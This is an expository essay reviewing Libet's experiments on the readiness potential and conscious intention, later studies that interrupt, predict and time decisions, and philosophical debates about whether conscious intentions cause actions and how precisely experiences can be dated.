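Libet's students reported their urges after they had moved, whereas Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people before they moved. Their 24 participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key with their right hand whenever they liked. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random moment before they pressed the key. They then had to hold back any movement and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard the tone.

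If the readiness potential is the brain activity that corresponds to an intention to move, it should be larger before tones that sounded while people were preparing to move than before other tones. Two earlier studies that interrupted people had found such a link. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that those studies had included trials on which the tone came too late for the person to stop. They therefore set aside the trials on which someone pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, about a quarter of all interrupted trials.

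The researchers analyzed the brain signals of the 20 participants who had a visible readiness potential. The late trials showed a clear build-up. In the other trials, the scalp signal in the quarter-second before the tone was about the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. The data were roughly 11 times more probable if the signal was the same in both kinds of trial than if it differed. When the researchers mixed the late trials back in with the "preparing" ones, a difference like the one in the earlier studies reappeared.

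The researchers then simulated several accounts of the signal. In the traditional account, an unconscious decision starts the build-up, and people who are interrupted after that point report that they were preparing. This predicts a difference between the two kinds of report, which the experiment did not find. The stochastic accumulator could reproduce the result, but only by assuming that people answer according to whether activity rises or falls just after the tone. The evidence for that assumption is weak. It implies a difference in the scalp signal after the tone, which the researchers did not see, perhaps because the brain's response to the sound hid it. The data would also look the same if people based their answers on some other feature of brain activity.

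One candidate for brain activity linked to the feeling of preparing is the beta rhythm, electrical activity of roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second that weakens over the motor cortex as people get ready to move. Activity in the lower part of this range was weaker before tones that sounded while people were preparing. One statistical test found the difference significant, but a second was inconclusive. Some earlier brain activity may well be connected with the feeling of preparing, even if the readiness potential is not.

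Researchers who defend the traditional view of the signal also have newer evidence. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, aimed to study actions more purposeful than a key press. Participants typed as many words as they could in a category such as animals. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. The researchers recorded brain activity in the second of two experiments and analyzed it for 26 people. Activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention than before other tones. By the time a tone interrupted an intention, this activity had also shifted toward the side of the brain that controls the hand that would type the first letter.

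The two results conflict, but the tasks were very different. Someone who has just thought of the word "giraffe" has a definite next action in mind, unlike someone waiting for an urge to press a key. Huang and colleagues did not ask people to hold back a movement that was already under way, so they could not isolate late trials the way Gavenas and colleagues did. They did discard the few responses that were neither "yes" nor "no", which made up 2.4 percent of responses in the experiment with brain recordings. Many of these seem to have been words that people could not stop themselves from typing.

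If Huang and colleagues are right, the readiness potential is more than an artifact of averaging. But they also estimate that people were aware of their intentions more than a second before they would have started typing, which is much earlier than W. This casts doubt on the gap between the readiness potential and the conscious intention, which Libet's argument depends on.

### Free and forced choices

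Fong and colleagues tested whether brain activity builds up to a threshold when people choose for reasons of their own, as it may before arbitrary movements. They compared free choices with forced ones in 49 adults. Participants saw a picture of a balloon. When it had two colors, they chose one, aiming to collect a colorful range of balloons for a party. When it had only one color, they had to take that. They pressed a key as soon as they had decided, always with the same finger, and indicated the color afterwards, which kept the decision separate from the choice of a hand. Forced choices took 0.86 seconds on average, and free ones took 1.10.

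In perceptual tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, two features suggest that a brain signal is tracking a decision as it forms. The signal rises more steeply when people respond quickly, and it reaches about the same level just before the response however long they take. Fong and colleagues found both features in a signal over the back of the head and in rhythms over the motor cortex, for both free and forced choices. They found no reliable difference between the two kinds of choice just before the response.

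The results for the readiness potential were less clear. Over the left motor cortex, it climbed to a similar level before most responses, but its slope did not depend consistently on how long people took to respond. Fong and colleagues suggest that it reflects a late stage of preparing the hand to move rather than the decision itself. They caution that their participants always used the same hand, whereas some studies that found decision-like build-ups in this signal had people choose between hands.

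Fong and colleagues did not ask when people became aware of their choices. Their study therefore does not bear on the argument from temporal order in the way implied by Enikos' *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* (2026), a Greek news report from November 2026 that presented the study as overturning what we know about free will. The study does suggest that a build-up toward a threshold can be the process of choosing while it is still going on. In a free choice between two balloons, activity in the first half-second may be part of weighing one color against the other, rather than the result of a decision the brain has already made.

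### Does the early activity fix the outcome?

Some writers still describe the early activity as if it made the movement inevitable. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a 2026 paper, describes the brains of Libet's participants as "already announcing the inevitability of a particular action" before they were conscious of the will to move. Libet's team averaged brain activity over movements that had taken place, which does not show that those movements were inevitable, and their participants also reported urges that they did not act on.

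Attempts to predict decisions come closer to testing whether earlier brain activity makes them inevitable, but they haven't shown this either. Brain scans predicted choices seconds ahead with about 60 percent accuracy. Predictions from single neurons were considerably better, but only in the last second or so before the reported urge. Gavenas and colleagues cite an attempt to forecast movements from scalp recordings in real time. It was right 78 percent of the time, with an average warning of 0.62 seconds, although the readiness potential usually begins more than 1.5 seconds before a movement.

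These imperfect predictions do not show that the outcome was still open, because a scanner that averages over thousands of cells might miss a signal that had already fully determined it. Better instruments may one day predict such choices much more accurately, but the experiments so far do not show how much more.

The shape of the readiness potential does not show when the time of a movement becomes fixed, because models that disagree about this can predict nearly the same average. Besides the stochastic accumulator, Gavenas and colleagues simulated a model in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed set randomly at the start of each trial. This model also produces a ramp like the readiness potential when one averages back from the movement. In the straight-line model, the time of the movement is fixed from the start unless something interferes, whereas in the stochastic accumulator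 it remains open until activity reaches the threshold. Gavenas and colleagues found that the straight-line model fitted their interruption data worse, but that comparison depends on their assumptions about how people answer when interrupted.

Experiments that ask people to stop give the best evidence of when a movement becomes unavoidable, and they place that moment long after the readiness potential begins. Gavenas and colleagues put this point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement. In their own experiment, most of the key presses that followed a tone came within 250 milliseconds of it, as expected if people could usually still stop when the tone came earlier. No experiment has shown that brain activity before this point had already determined whether the person would move.

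## What is supposed to count as a conscious cause?

Libet's students used a clock to report when they first became aware of wanting to move. Writers have described what the students timed as an urge, a decision or an intention. These are different things, and a person may have one for some time before noticing it. Whether the clock times bear on the causes of the movement depends on whether the urge, the decision or the intention is supposed to be the cause.

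### Urges, decisions, intentions and awareness

A woman at a dull party feels an urge to leave, but she could feel that all evening and still stay. At ten o'clock she decides to leave. Mele's *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* defines a decision as a momentary act of forming an intention, in response to uncertainty about what to do. The intention she forms lasts while she finds her coat and says goodbye. She may also become aware of this intention, though not necessarily at the moment she forms it.

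People often have intentions without having made a decision. When Mele reached his office one morning, he intended to unlock the door, but he had nothing to decide because he had no doubt about what to do. People can also have an intention before they notice it. Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious*, describes someone who is choosing between three houses, resolves to sleep on it, and later notices that they have already settled on one.

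The clock in Libet's experiment gives only the time of awareness, W. Several philosophers have therefore objected, as Ota (2020) mentions in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, that the will to move and awareness of it are separate mental states, so the will could have existed for some time before W. Suppose a student formed an intention 600 milliseconds before moving and noticed it 200 milliseconds before. An accurate report would put W at 200 milliseconds, but the intention would have come before a readiness potential that began at 550 milliseconds.

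Libet and Mele disagree about when the students decided to move. Libet placed the decision at the start of the readiness potential, but Mele thinks that if the students made decisions at all, they did so around W. The clock reports cannot settle this, because both men can accept that the students became aware of something about 200 milliseconds before moving.

According to Slors, Mele has also suggested that the students were aware only of an urge, which they then either vetoed or turned into an intention by approving it. This fits their reports of urges they did not act on. Mele's suggestion would also place the intention after W and give consciousness a part in forming it. Slors replies that the conscious approval might have no effect of its own if an unconscious approval had already started the movement.

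### The intention or the awareness of it?

The phrase "conscious intention" is ambiguous in a way that affects the whole argument. According to Mathieson, people who say that a conscious intention caused an action might mean either that the intention caused it and the person happened to be conscious of the intention, or that the person's consciousness of the intention caused it.

An intention can cause an action even if awareness of the intention does not. A driver who means to turn left at the church may do so while thinking about dinner, unaware of the intention at the time. The intention still explains why the car turned left.

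If W is the time of awareness, a late W is at most evidence that awareness came too late to play a certain part in the movement. Someone could accept this and still hold that the students' intentions moved their wrists. Roediger and colleagues claim that a "conscious intention" cannot cause an action if brain activity comes before it, but they do not make clear whether they are denying that the intention causes the action or that awareness of the intention does.

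Mathieson finds the same ambiguity among people who argue that consciousness has effects. The psychologists Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, for example, cite evidence that golfers improve more if they add mental practice to physical practice. This shows that imagining a shot can affect how someone plays, but not that being conscious of the imagining contributes anything, because the researchers did not vary whether the imagining was conscious.

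### Must a conscious cause be non-physical?

Some scientists assume that consciousness, if it did anything, would have to act on the brain from outside. Mathieson quotes the neuroscientist Susan Pockett, who found it hard to see how consciousness could "break into" the chain of events in the brain. He also quotes similar remarks by Oakley and Halligan, who argue that unconscious processes do all the causing.

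Anyone who starts from this assumption, and who also thinks that physical causes are enough to explain every movement, does not need to time the urge. They would have to conclude that it did not move the wrist even if it had come before any detectable brain activity.

Serious arguments that experience is not physical don't involve timing either. Chalmers asks us to imagine a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, and argues that if such a being is possible, experience is something beyond the physical facts. Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about color. If she learns something new when she first sees red, he argues, then not all facts are physical.

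Mathieson favors Stoljar's reply that we may be ignorant of some physical facts relevant to experience. If so, we cannot be confident that we have imagined a complete physical duplicate, or someone who knows all the physical facts. This reply weakens the arguments without showing that experience is physical, and Mathieson recommends that researchers assume neither view when interpreting experiments.

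Mele's practical test is to ask whether either a conscious intention or its physical correlates are among the causes of a movement. He defines the correlates as the physical states that go with the intention and with the person's consciousness of it. If the correlates help cause the movement, he counts this as evidence that the intention does too. He points out that no experiment could separate an intention from its correlates to see what each does by itself.

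Mele uses the term "scientific epiphenomenalism" for the view that neither conscious intentions nor their neural correlates cause actions, and he attributes this view to Wegner. It is a bolder claim than Huxley's, since Huxley never doubted that the brain events underlying our feelings move our limbs. Experiments could refute it by showing that the correlates are causes. A philosopher can still argue that the intention itself does nothing, and Mele accepts that no scientific finding would settle that dispute.

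Mele describes an experiment to show what would count against scientific epiphenomenalism. He imagines asking people to decide consciously to flex a wrist immediately, and to flex in response to that decision. If they can do this, their decisions or the physical correlates are among the causes of the flexing, just as a starting signal is among the causes of what people do in response to it. This makes the question clearer but does not answer it. Flexing in response to a decision means flexing because of it, so a scientific epiphenomenalist would say that the participants only seem to comply.

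### Must a conscious cause be uncaused?

Requiring a conscious cause to have no earlier causes also makes measurement unnecessary. The biologist Robert Sapolsky, whom Mathieson quotes, asks to see a neuron or brain that produces behavior independently of "the sum of its biological past". No brain could pass this test, whatever the order of awareness and brain activity.

The demand is easy to miss because it can come from the design of the experiment. Slors describes an analysis by the neuroscientists Schüür and Haggard of tasks in which people move whenever they like. The experimenters give no signal to move, and participants have no reason to prefer one moment to another. Without a signal or a reason, people may think that only the conscious self is left to start the movement. Schüür and Haggard compare this idea of the self to Aristotle's unmoved mover, which causes change but is not itself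 changed by anything.

Some researchers similarly restrict the word "intentional" to actions that nothing external triggered. Ordinary speakers use the word more broadly. Mele and a colleague told 202 people about a driver who presses the gas pedal when a traffic light turns green. About 97 percent agreed that she pressed it intentionally, and 94 percent agreed that she intended to.

Slors argues that experiments like Libet's could hardly have had a different result. He distinguishes intentions that we consciously form from intentions that we merely become conscious of. A family that compares destinations and decides to spend its vacation in France consciously forms an intention. Someone who discovers a craving for banana ice cream only when the shopkeeper asks for an order merely becomes conscious of an intention. Libet's students had nothing to weigh, so on this account their intentions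 must have formed unconsciously before the students noticed them.

Even when people do weigh options, much of the process may be unconscious. Slors cites two experiments from the early twentieth century. In one, Karl Marbe asked trained observers to lift two weights and judge which was heavier. They felt the weights and knew their answer, but could not observe themselves reaching it. Henry Watt then tested whether people miss such processes only because they happen quickly. He gave people a word and asked for another related to it in a particular way, such as "lion" for "wolf". Even when they concentrated on the search for the second word, they experienced no searching.

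Slors admits that these results might not meet modern standards. He still thinks consciousness is necessary for forming some intentions, because nobody can choose from a menu without taking in what is on it. That is plausible, but he has not shown that the information must be conscious to affect the choice. An epiphenomenalist could say that unconscious reading of the menu causes the choice and that the experience of reading it is a by-product.

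### Agreeing to move later

Libet's students had another conscious intention long before any readiness potential in the experiment. When they agreed to take part, they intended to flex a wrist at some point during each trial. Philosophers call an intention to do something later a distal intention, and an intention to do it now a proximal intention. Libet's clock was meant to capture awareness of the proximal kind. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) write in *The performance of mind* that the participants had already consciously decided to act, and that their awareness of exactly when they would act came late.

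It is hard to deny that this agreement helped to cause the movements. If a student had refused, there would have been no flexing to record. Brain activity, such as that involved in hearing the instructions, also came before the agreement. Anyone who thinks that earlier brain activity rules out an intention as a cause could make the same argument about the agreement, but it would be no stronger.

The agreement does not explain why a student moved at one moment rather than another. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), distinguishes two kinds of cause that help to separate these questions. A triggering cause is an event that sets off the effect. A structuring cause is what makes that trigger produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but only because of how people built and programmed the computer.

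Slors applies this to intentions. Suppose a driver who has just paid a large fine resolves to brake at yellow lights. A week later a light turns yellow and the driver brakes without thinking. The light is the triggering cause, and the resolution is a structuring cause, because it gave the driver a disposition to brake in response to yellow lights. When Libet's students agreed to the task, they likewise gave themselves a disposition to flex. The trigger was internal and may have been only a random fluctuation in brain activity.

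The stochastic accumulator shows how the two kinds of cause could work together, if its constant input corresponds to the standing intention to move. With the settings used earlier, activity averages 0.22 and typically fluctuates by about 0.1 in either direction, so an ordinary fluctuation can carry it to the threshold of 0.298. Without the input, activity would fluctuate around zero and reach the threshold only through a chance rise about three times the typical size, so the simulated person would move far less often. Fluctuations set the time of each movement, but ordinary fluctuations lead to movement only because of the input.

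Pacherie, in *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, concludes that an intention does not have to initiate an action to help cause it. On her account, a distal intention continues to operate after the person has formed a proximal one, so both control the action at once. She thinks that triggering causes explain why a movement occurs at a certain time, while structuring causes explain why situations of that sort lead to that movement rather than another. She grants that Dretske's account needs much more work to show how structuring causes could produce behavior as flexible as ours.

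This greatly weakens the inference from a late W to the conclusion that no conscious intention affected the movement. But it doesn't show that the agreement had its effect because it was conscious, since someone who thinks awareness of an urge is a by-product may think the same of awareness of a promise.

### Plans to act when a situation arises

Psychologists have studied distal intentions directly. Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term "implementation intention" for a plan of the form "when X happens, I will do Y", which can link an action to a particular time and place. He contrasted it with a goal intention, which specifies only what a person wants to achieve, such as getting more exercise.

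Mathieson (2024), in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, describes two studies of whether making a specific plan helps people do what they intend. In the first, women had the goal of examining their own breasts during the following month. Among those who strongly intended to do it, all the women who made a specific plan did the examination, compared with 53 percent of those who made no such plan. In the second, 29 percent of students exercised vigorously for 20 minutes in the following week. The figure was 39 percent among students who were told how exercise reduces the risk of heart disease, and 91 percent among those who were told this and also made a plan.

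Effects this large are not typical. Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, so the average person with a plan did better than roughly three quarters of the people without one. A later analysis of 642 tests found average effects of between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated.

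These studies are strong evidence that planning affects behavior, even days later, but much weaker evidence that being conscious of a plan does. In *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, Mathieson objects that the researchers varied whether people had a plan, not whether they were conscious of it. Everyone who had a plan was conscious of making it. To isolate the effect of consciousness, researchers would have to compare people who had the same plan but differed in whether they were conscious of it.

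Yet in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, Mathieson uses the same studies to argue that consciousness does make a difference. He knows of no experiment in which unconscious plans worked as well as conscious ones, and he challenges epiphenomenalists to explain the results another way. They can reply that the plan itself explains the results. In Gollwitzer's account, a plan links a situation to a response, and the action then starts without conscious intent. Without an experiment on unconscious plans, both explanations remain open.

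Mathieson also defines an access-conscious state as one whose normal effects are enhanced, for instance by becoming more likely to occur. It follows from this definition, without any experiment, that an access-conscious plan will be more effective than the same plan without access consciousness. This leaves open whether phenomenal consciousness makes any difference.

### How acting feels

Ota thinks that these replies overlook the reason why people found Libet's results surprising. Most of us have no theory about whether intentions are caused, but we do have the experience of starting our own actions. Rather than defending the usual argument, Ota asks whether this experience is accurate, and supposes for the sake of argument that unconscious brain activity does trigger the movements. The new argument goes like this:

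1. The students experienced their movements as originating in consciousness, but unconscious brain activity triggered them, so the experience was inaccurate.
2. If the experience was inaccurate, the students did not freely will their movements in the way they experienced themselves as doing.
3. Everyday actions feel the same in this respect, so the same is true of them.
4. Therefore, we do not freely will everyday actions in the way we experience ourselves as doing.

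The idea of an uncaused cause reappears here as a description of how willing feels. Ota quotes the philosopher David Rosenthal, who wrote that we typically experience our conscious volitions "as uncaused". If that is right, pointing out that an intention with earlier causes can still cause a movement does not help. Pointing to the students' agreement to take part does not help either. According to Ota, the experience of acting spans a few seconds at most, so we do not experience an intention formed long before as the source of the movement.

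Ota also cites surveys in which people were more likely to attribute freedom to immediate intentions than to distal ones, and to actions without deliberation than to actions with it. If these findings are right, Libet's task is closer to the ordinary idea of a free action than Slors allows.

Daniel Dennett and Richard Holton have suggested that people who say acting feels uncaused are confusing not feeling its causes with feeling that it has none. Ota replies that we do not feel the causes of a headache either, yet nobody says that headaches feel uncaused. This is a good reply, but people regard themselves as the source of their actions and not of their headaches, so they may be more likely to take a failure to notice an action's earlier causes as evidence that there were none.

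There is little evidence about what Libet's own students experienced. Ota relies on Libet's account, in which their urges appeared "out of nowhere" and they felt in control of whether to act. Such an urge sounds more like something a person notices than something they consciously create, and Slors understands these cases that way. Ota acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how free people feel in experiments like Libet's.

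Even if Ota is right, the conclusion is about whether the experience is accurate, not whether it has effects. People can be wrong about where an experience came from and still act because of it. A composer may write down a melody because it came to mind, believing it came from nowhere when she had heard it on the radio as a child.

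## How precisely can an experience be dated?

An experience can seem to occur at a different time from when it actually occurs, much as a diary entry can have the wrong date. For example, a person may begin to feel a tap on the hand at one moment but feel it as having happened slightly earlier.

The argument from temporal order depends on when the experience occurred. Libet's students gave only the time at which their urge seemed to occur. If those times were more than about 350 milliseconds too late, the urge could have come before the brain activity.

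### What a clock report measures

Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review more than a century of experiments with such clocks. They treat a report as the sum of three parts:

reported time = time of the event + delay before awareness + bias

The bias covers everything that makes people misjudge the pointer's position, such as eye movements or a tendency to remember a moving object as further along than it was. It can be positive or negative, so people can date an event to a time before it happened.

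Libet's students dated the skin pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. They cannot have felt a pulse before it arrived, so they must have felt it afterwards and dated it wrongly. They would have given the same report if they had felt it after 100 milliseconds and misdated it by 150, or felt it after 500 milliseconds and misdated it by 550. The argument from temporal order needs the time of awareness, which is the time of the event plus the delay before the person feels it, but researchers can measure only the combined effect of that delay and the dating error.

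They cannot measure even that for an urge. Han and colleagues object that using the skin pulses to correct W, as Libet did, works only if urges and pulses take equally long to reach awareness. The position of the spot also takes time to reach awareness, and people may perceive a moving object sooner than a brief event. For example, when a light flashes beside a moving object, the flash seems to lag behind it.

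### How large are the errors?

Astronomers encountered this problem long before psychologists did. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job because the times he recorded for stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match his supervisor's. Friedrich Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers differ consistently in the times they record.

People who watch clocks in laboratories differ in the same way. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues that Han and colleagues describe, some people dated a sound 40 milliseconds too early on average and others 33 milliseconds too late. Reports from the same person typically varied by about 111 milliseconds. Averaging 40 reports would cut that random variation to about 18 milliseconds (111 ÷ √40), but it would not reduce a constant bias. Group averages in different studies have ranged from 166 milliseconds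 too early to 95 too late.

Those are errors about sounds, whose real times the experimenters knew. When Miller and colleagues asked people when they had decided to press a key, people placed 10 to 15 percent of their decisions after the keypress. They were more likely misdating the decision, or dating something else, such as the moment when they felt sure they had pressed, than pressing before they had decided.

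The clock also cannot be used to date an early intention correctly. The pointer returns to the same place every 2.56 seconds, so researchers have to assume which turn a participant means, and they usually choose the position nearest to the movement. If someone became aware of an intention 1.5 seconds before pressing the key and reported the pointer's position perfectly, the researchers would record the intention as coming 1.06 seconds after the press.

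Even so, the reports carry some information. Kang and colleagues asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and to report when they became aware of having decided. People gave earlier times when the direction was easier to see, as one would expect if they were dating a real decision. A method can show that one kind of decision comes sooner than another even if it is too imprecise to date any single decision.

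### Moving the reported time

Researchers have also tried to change W by interfering with the brain or with what people perceive. *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (Lau and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disturb the presupplementary motor area, a region at the front of the brain that helps to prepare movements. When the pulses were applied after people had moved, people dated their intention earlier and their movement later than they otherwise would, by a few tens of milliseconds at most. The effect was about the same whether the pulse came immediately after the movement or 200 milliseconds later.

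The later pulse came roughly 400 milliseconds after the moment when people usually say they felt the urge, so it could not have changed when an earlier urge occurred. Either it changed how people dated an urge they had already felt, or the experience of the urge was not complete until after the movement. The result does not show which.

In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people moved, to make the movement seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to move. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun to act. In another experiment, people watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds made them report deciding 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely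 infer when they decided from when they seem to have moved.

Delayed feedback also affects when people feel they moved. In *A HTML5 open source tool to conduct studies based on Libet’s clock*, 57 people pressed a key and received feedback either immediately or half a second later. They judged the keypress to be about 4 milliseconds later than it really was when the feedback was immediate, and about 41 milliseconds later when it was delayed.

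Some changes to feedback do not affect when people report intending to move. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, reasoned that if signals from the body feed the build-up of activity that leads to a spontaneous movement, numbing the hand should delay both the intention and the keypress. Before blocks of the clock task, 78 people put the hand they would use into water at 10°C for 20 seconds. For comparison, they also tried warm water, and cold water on the other hand. Numbing the hand made no difference to the timing of the intention or the keypress. This does not conflict with the results of Banks and Isham, because cold water weakens the feeling in a hand without making the movement seem to happen later.

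W has also moved earlier. MindBlog's *Modulating movement intention and the extended present with tDCS* (2015) describes work by Douglas and colleagues, who passed a weak direct current through the scalp and found that people reported their intentions about 60 to 70 milliseconds earlier. The current may have changed the brain activity behind the intention, so here the intention itself may have come earlier.

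The difference is much larger when researchers ask about intentions before people act, as Huang and colleagues did in their typing task. Their figure of more than a second depends on an estimate of when people would have started typing if they had not been interrupted. The researchers based this estimate on the pauses between words during uninterrupted typing.

| What researchers did | Change in the reported intention or decision | Effect on a gap of 350 ms |
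|---|---|---|
| Magnetic pulse after the movement | earlier by a few tens of ms at most | slightly smaller |
| Weak current through the scalp | 60–70 ms earlier | 280–290 ms |
| Beep 5–60 ms after the movement | later, in step with the beep | larger |
| Video of the hand delayed by 120 ms | 44 ms later | 394 ms |
| Cold water on the hand | none found | unchanged |
| Question before the movement, in a typing task | over 800 ms earlier than Libet's W | reversed, if it applies to Libet's task |

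None of the shifts from altered feedback or brain stimulation could put the urge before the readiness potential in Libet's typical series. Delayed feedback makes W later, which widens the gap. Correcting for an error of 95 milliseconds, the largest late error Han and colleagues report for sounds, would shrink the gap from 350 to about 255 milliseconds. The same correction would reverse the order in the five series where the brain activity began only 87 milliseconds before W, but only if one judges the onset by eye, as Libet's team did.

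The order of the urge and the movement is less secure, because they are only about 200 milliseconds apart, and Libet's correction makes the gap smaller. Banks and Isham reversed this order in people's reports by playing a beep after the movement. Because the beep changed the reports, they are poor evidence of when anyone decided. They don't prove that the decision came too late to cause the movement, the way pain comes too late to make a hand pull back from a hot stove.

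Whether the typing result could reverse Libet's order depends on why it differs from W. Huang and colleagues point out that people who report an intention after acting may date it too close to the action. They also describe a model by Matsuhashi and Hallett in which preparation for a movement passes two thresholds. After the lower one, people notice an intention if someone asks. After the higher one, they notice it without prompting, and they report the time of this noticing on Libet's clock. If the model is right, W may date the later stage fairly accurately, but it is unclear whether the earlier stage counts as experience. People at that stage could report an intention if asked, but they may not feel it until then.

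*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013) suggests that people instructed to report when they decided or felt an urge to move may give the time of their final decision and leave out when they began to consider moving. If so, the brain activity before the reported time (W) was not necessarily unconscious.

### Half a second of stimulation

Libet studied the timing of experience before he turned to decisions. *Tempo e consciência* (Pessoa, 2020) traces how these studies developed. From the 1960s, Libet worked with the neurosurgeon Bertram Feinstein, whose patients were awake during brain operations for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Libet stimulated the part of the cortex that receives signals from the skin and asked the patients what they felt.

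When the current was barely strong enough to produce any feeling, the patients felt nothing unless the pulses continued for about half a second. Libet inferred that conscious sensations in general take about that long to form. But he had measured how long the stimulation had to last and whether the patient felt anything, neither of which shows when a feeling began. Raising the current from 1.3 to 3 milliamperes also reduced the necessary time to about a tenth of a second.

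Libet found more support in an experiment on masking, in which a later stimulus prevents people from perceiving an earlier one. A faint prick on the hand reaches the cortex in about 20 milliseconds. If he began a fairly strong cortical stimulus within 200 to 500 milliseconds after it arrived, the patient did not feel the prick. He concluded that the brain was still working on the sensation when he interrupted it.

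He then reversed the order, starting a weak cortical stimulus and pricking the hand while it continued. If the prick and the cortical stimulus each took half a second to reach awareness, patients should have felt the prick second. But they said they felt the prick first, even when it came only about 100 milliseconds before the end of the half-second of cortical stimulation needed for awareness. When it came at the end, the sensations seemed simultaneous.

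Libet explained this by what he called backward referral. The patient becomes aware of the prick late but experiences it as having occurred when its signal first reached the brain. That first arrival serves as a time marker. Direct stimulation of the cortex produces no such marker, so the patient does not date the resulting sensation back.

The idea is easier to assess with a particular case. Suppose the prick comes 400 milliseconds after the cortical stimulus starts.

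| Account | Cortical sensation begins | Prick sensation begins | Backward referral needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet: each takes 500 ms | 500 ms | 900 ms | Yes |
| Churchland: cortex takes 1,000 ms, prick takes 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 900 ms | No |
| People feel the prick almost at once | 500 ms | just after 400 ms | No |

In 1981 the philosopher Patricia Churchland proposed the account in the middle row, which also predicts that a prick at 500 milliseconds will seem simultaneous with the cortical sensation, since both would begin at 1,000 milliseconds. Libet answered with indirect experimental arguments for his own figures, and Pessoa sides with him. The account in the bottom row fits the order equally well but does not by itself explain the masking result. A defender could say that people feel the prick quickly and the later stimulus erases their memory of it.

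Libet's best evidence for referral came from stimulating the pathway that carries signals from the skin into the cortex. This stimulation also had to last about half a second before patients felt anything. Yet when he pricked the skin as the stimulation began, the patients felt both at the same time. If the feeling arose only after half a second, they must have dated it back to the start of the stimulation. But a weak feeling might begin early and need continued stimulation to become strong enough to remember and report.

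In *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), the neurophysiologist John Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper defended the view that mind and brain are distinct and act on each other. Eccles argued from the results that no process in the nervous system could explain how people date experiences back in time, and suggested that the self-conscious mind had learned to do it. If he were right, the mismatch between felt time and brain time would be evidence for dualism.

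The mismatch does not support that conclusion. A computer can sort messages by time sent, even if they arrived in a different order, because each carries a time stamp. Pessoa suggests the brain could order events similarly, by reading a record made when their signals first arrived. Libet himself thought the mismatch made the view that experiences are brain events harder to defend, but not impossible.

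Other critics questioned the half-second itself. According to Han and colleagues, Susan Pockett argued that current applied to the cortex is too unlike normal input to show how long normal sensations take, because it does not reproduce the spatial pattern of signals from the skin. Gomes distinguished the time a process takes to build up from the delay before its effect. He imagined a nerve structure that needs 200 milliseconds of pulses before it is excited enough to make a muscle contract 50 milliseconds later. The contraction begins 250 milliseconds after the first pulse, but the real delay is 50 milliseconds. Similarly, weak pulses might take half a second to excite the cortex enough to produce a sensation, while an ordinary prick might need no such build-up.

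Given these criticisms, Libet's half-second delay is a finding about weak artificial stimulation, not about experience in general. If people became aware of urges half a second late and dated them back, they would become aware of them about 300 milliseconds after the movement. But Libet's own theory gives little reason to expect such backdating, because his time marker depends on a signal arriving from the senses, and an urge arises inside the brain.

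### The spot that changes color

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne doubt that awareness always has an exact time. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), they discuss an illusion called color phi. A red spot lights up for 150 milliseconds, and after a gap of 50 milliseconds a green spot lights up a short distance away. Neither spot moves, but people see a single spot that moves across and turns from red to green about halfway. The brain had no information about the green light until it came on, yet people say they saw the color change before they saw the spot reach the second position.

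There are two obvious ways to explain this, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call Orwellian and Stalinesque. The first is named after George Orwell, whose novel *1984* describes officials who rewrite the historical record. On this account, people first experience a red spot and then a green one, with no movement. The brain then revises their memory, so they sincerely recall a spot that moved and changed color. The second is named after Stalin's show trials, in which the court heard false evidence prepared in advance. On this account, the brain delays the conscious experience until it has processed the green light and added the movement, and people remember that experience correctly.

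Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience red may not decide between the two accounts. Suppose they press just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows. An Orwellian would say that they experienced the red spot at once. A Stalinesque theorist would say that they pressed in response to unconscious processing and became aware of the spot afterwards. Asking people what they experienced does not help either, since both accounts predict the same description.

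Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that on this small time scale there is no fact about which account is right. They think the choice seems real only because we imagine a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. If there were such a place, an experience would occur when its content arrived there. On their Multiple Drafts model, different parts of the brain identify color, position and movement at different times, and the results compete and are continually revised. Each of these brain events has a definite time, but none of them marks the moment when the experience becomes conscious.

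If an urge has no exact moment of becoming conscious, there may be no answer to whether it became conscious before or after another event a fraction of a second away. This would undermine the argument from temporal order more deeply than any measurement error. Dennett and Kinsbourne apply their model to Libet's results on the timing of sensations and intentions.

Their critics reply that a difference nobody can detect may still be real. Block objected that the argument begs the question against phenomenal consciousness. On the Orwellian account, the viewer briefly had the felt experience of a motionless red spot followed by a green one, and on the Stalinesque account the viewer never did. If felt experience is more than what people can remember and report, the two accounts describe different experiences, even if the difference is brief.

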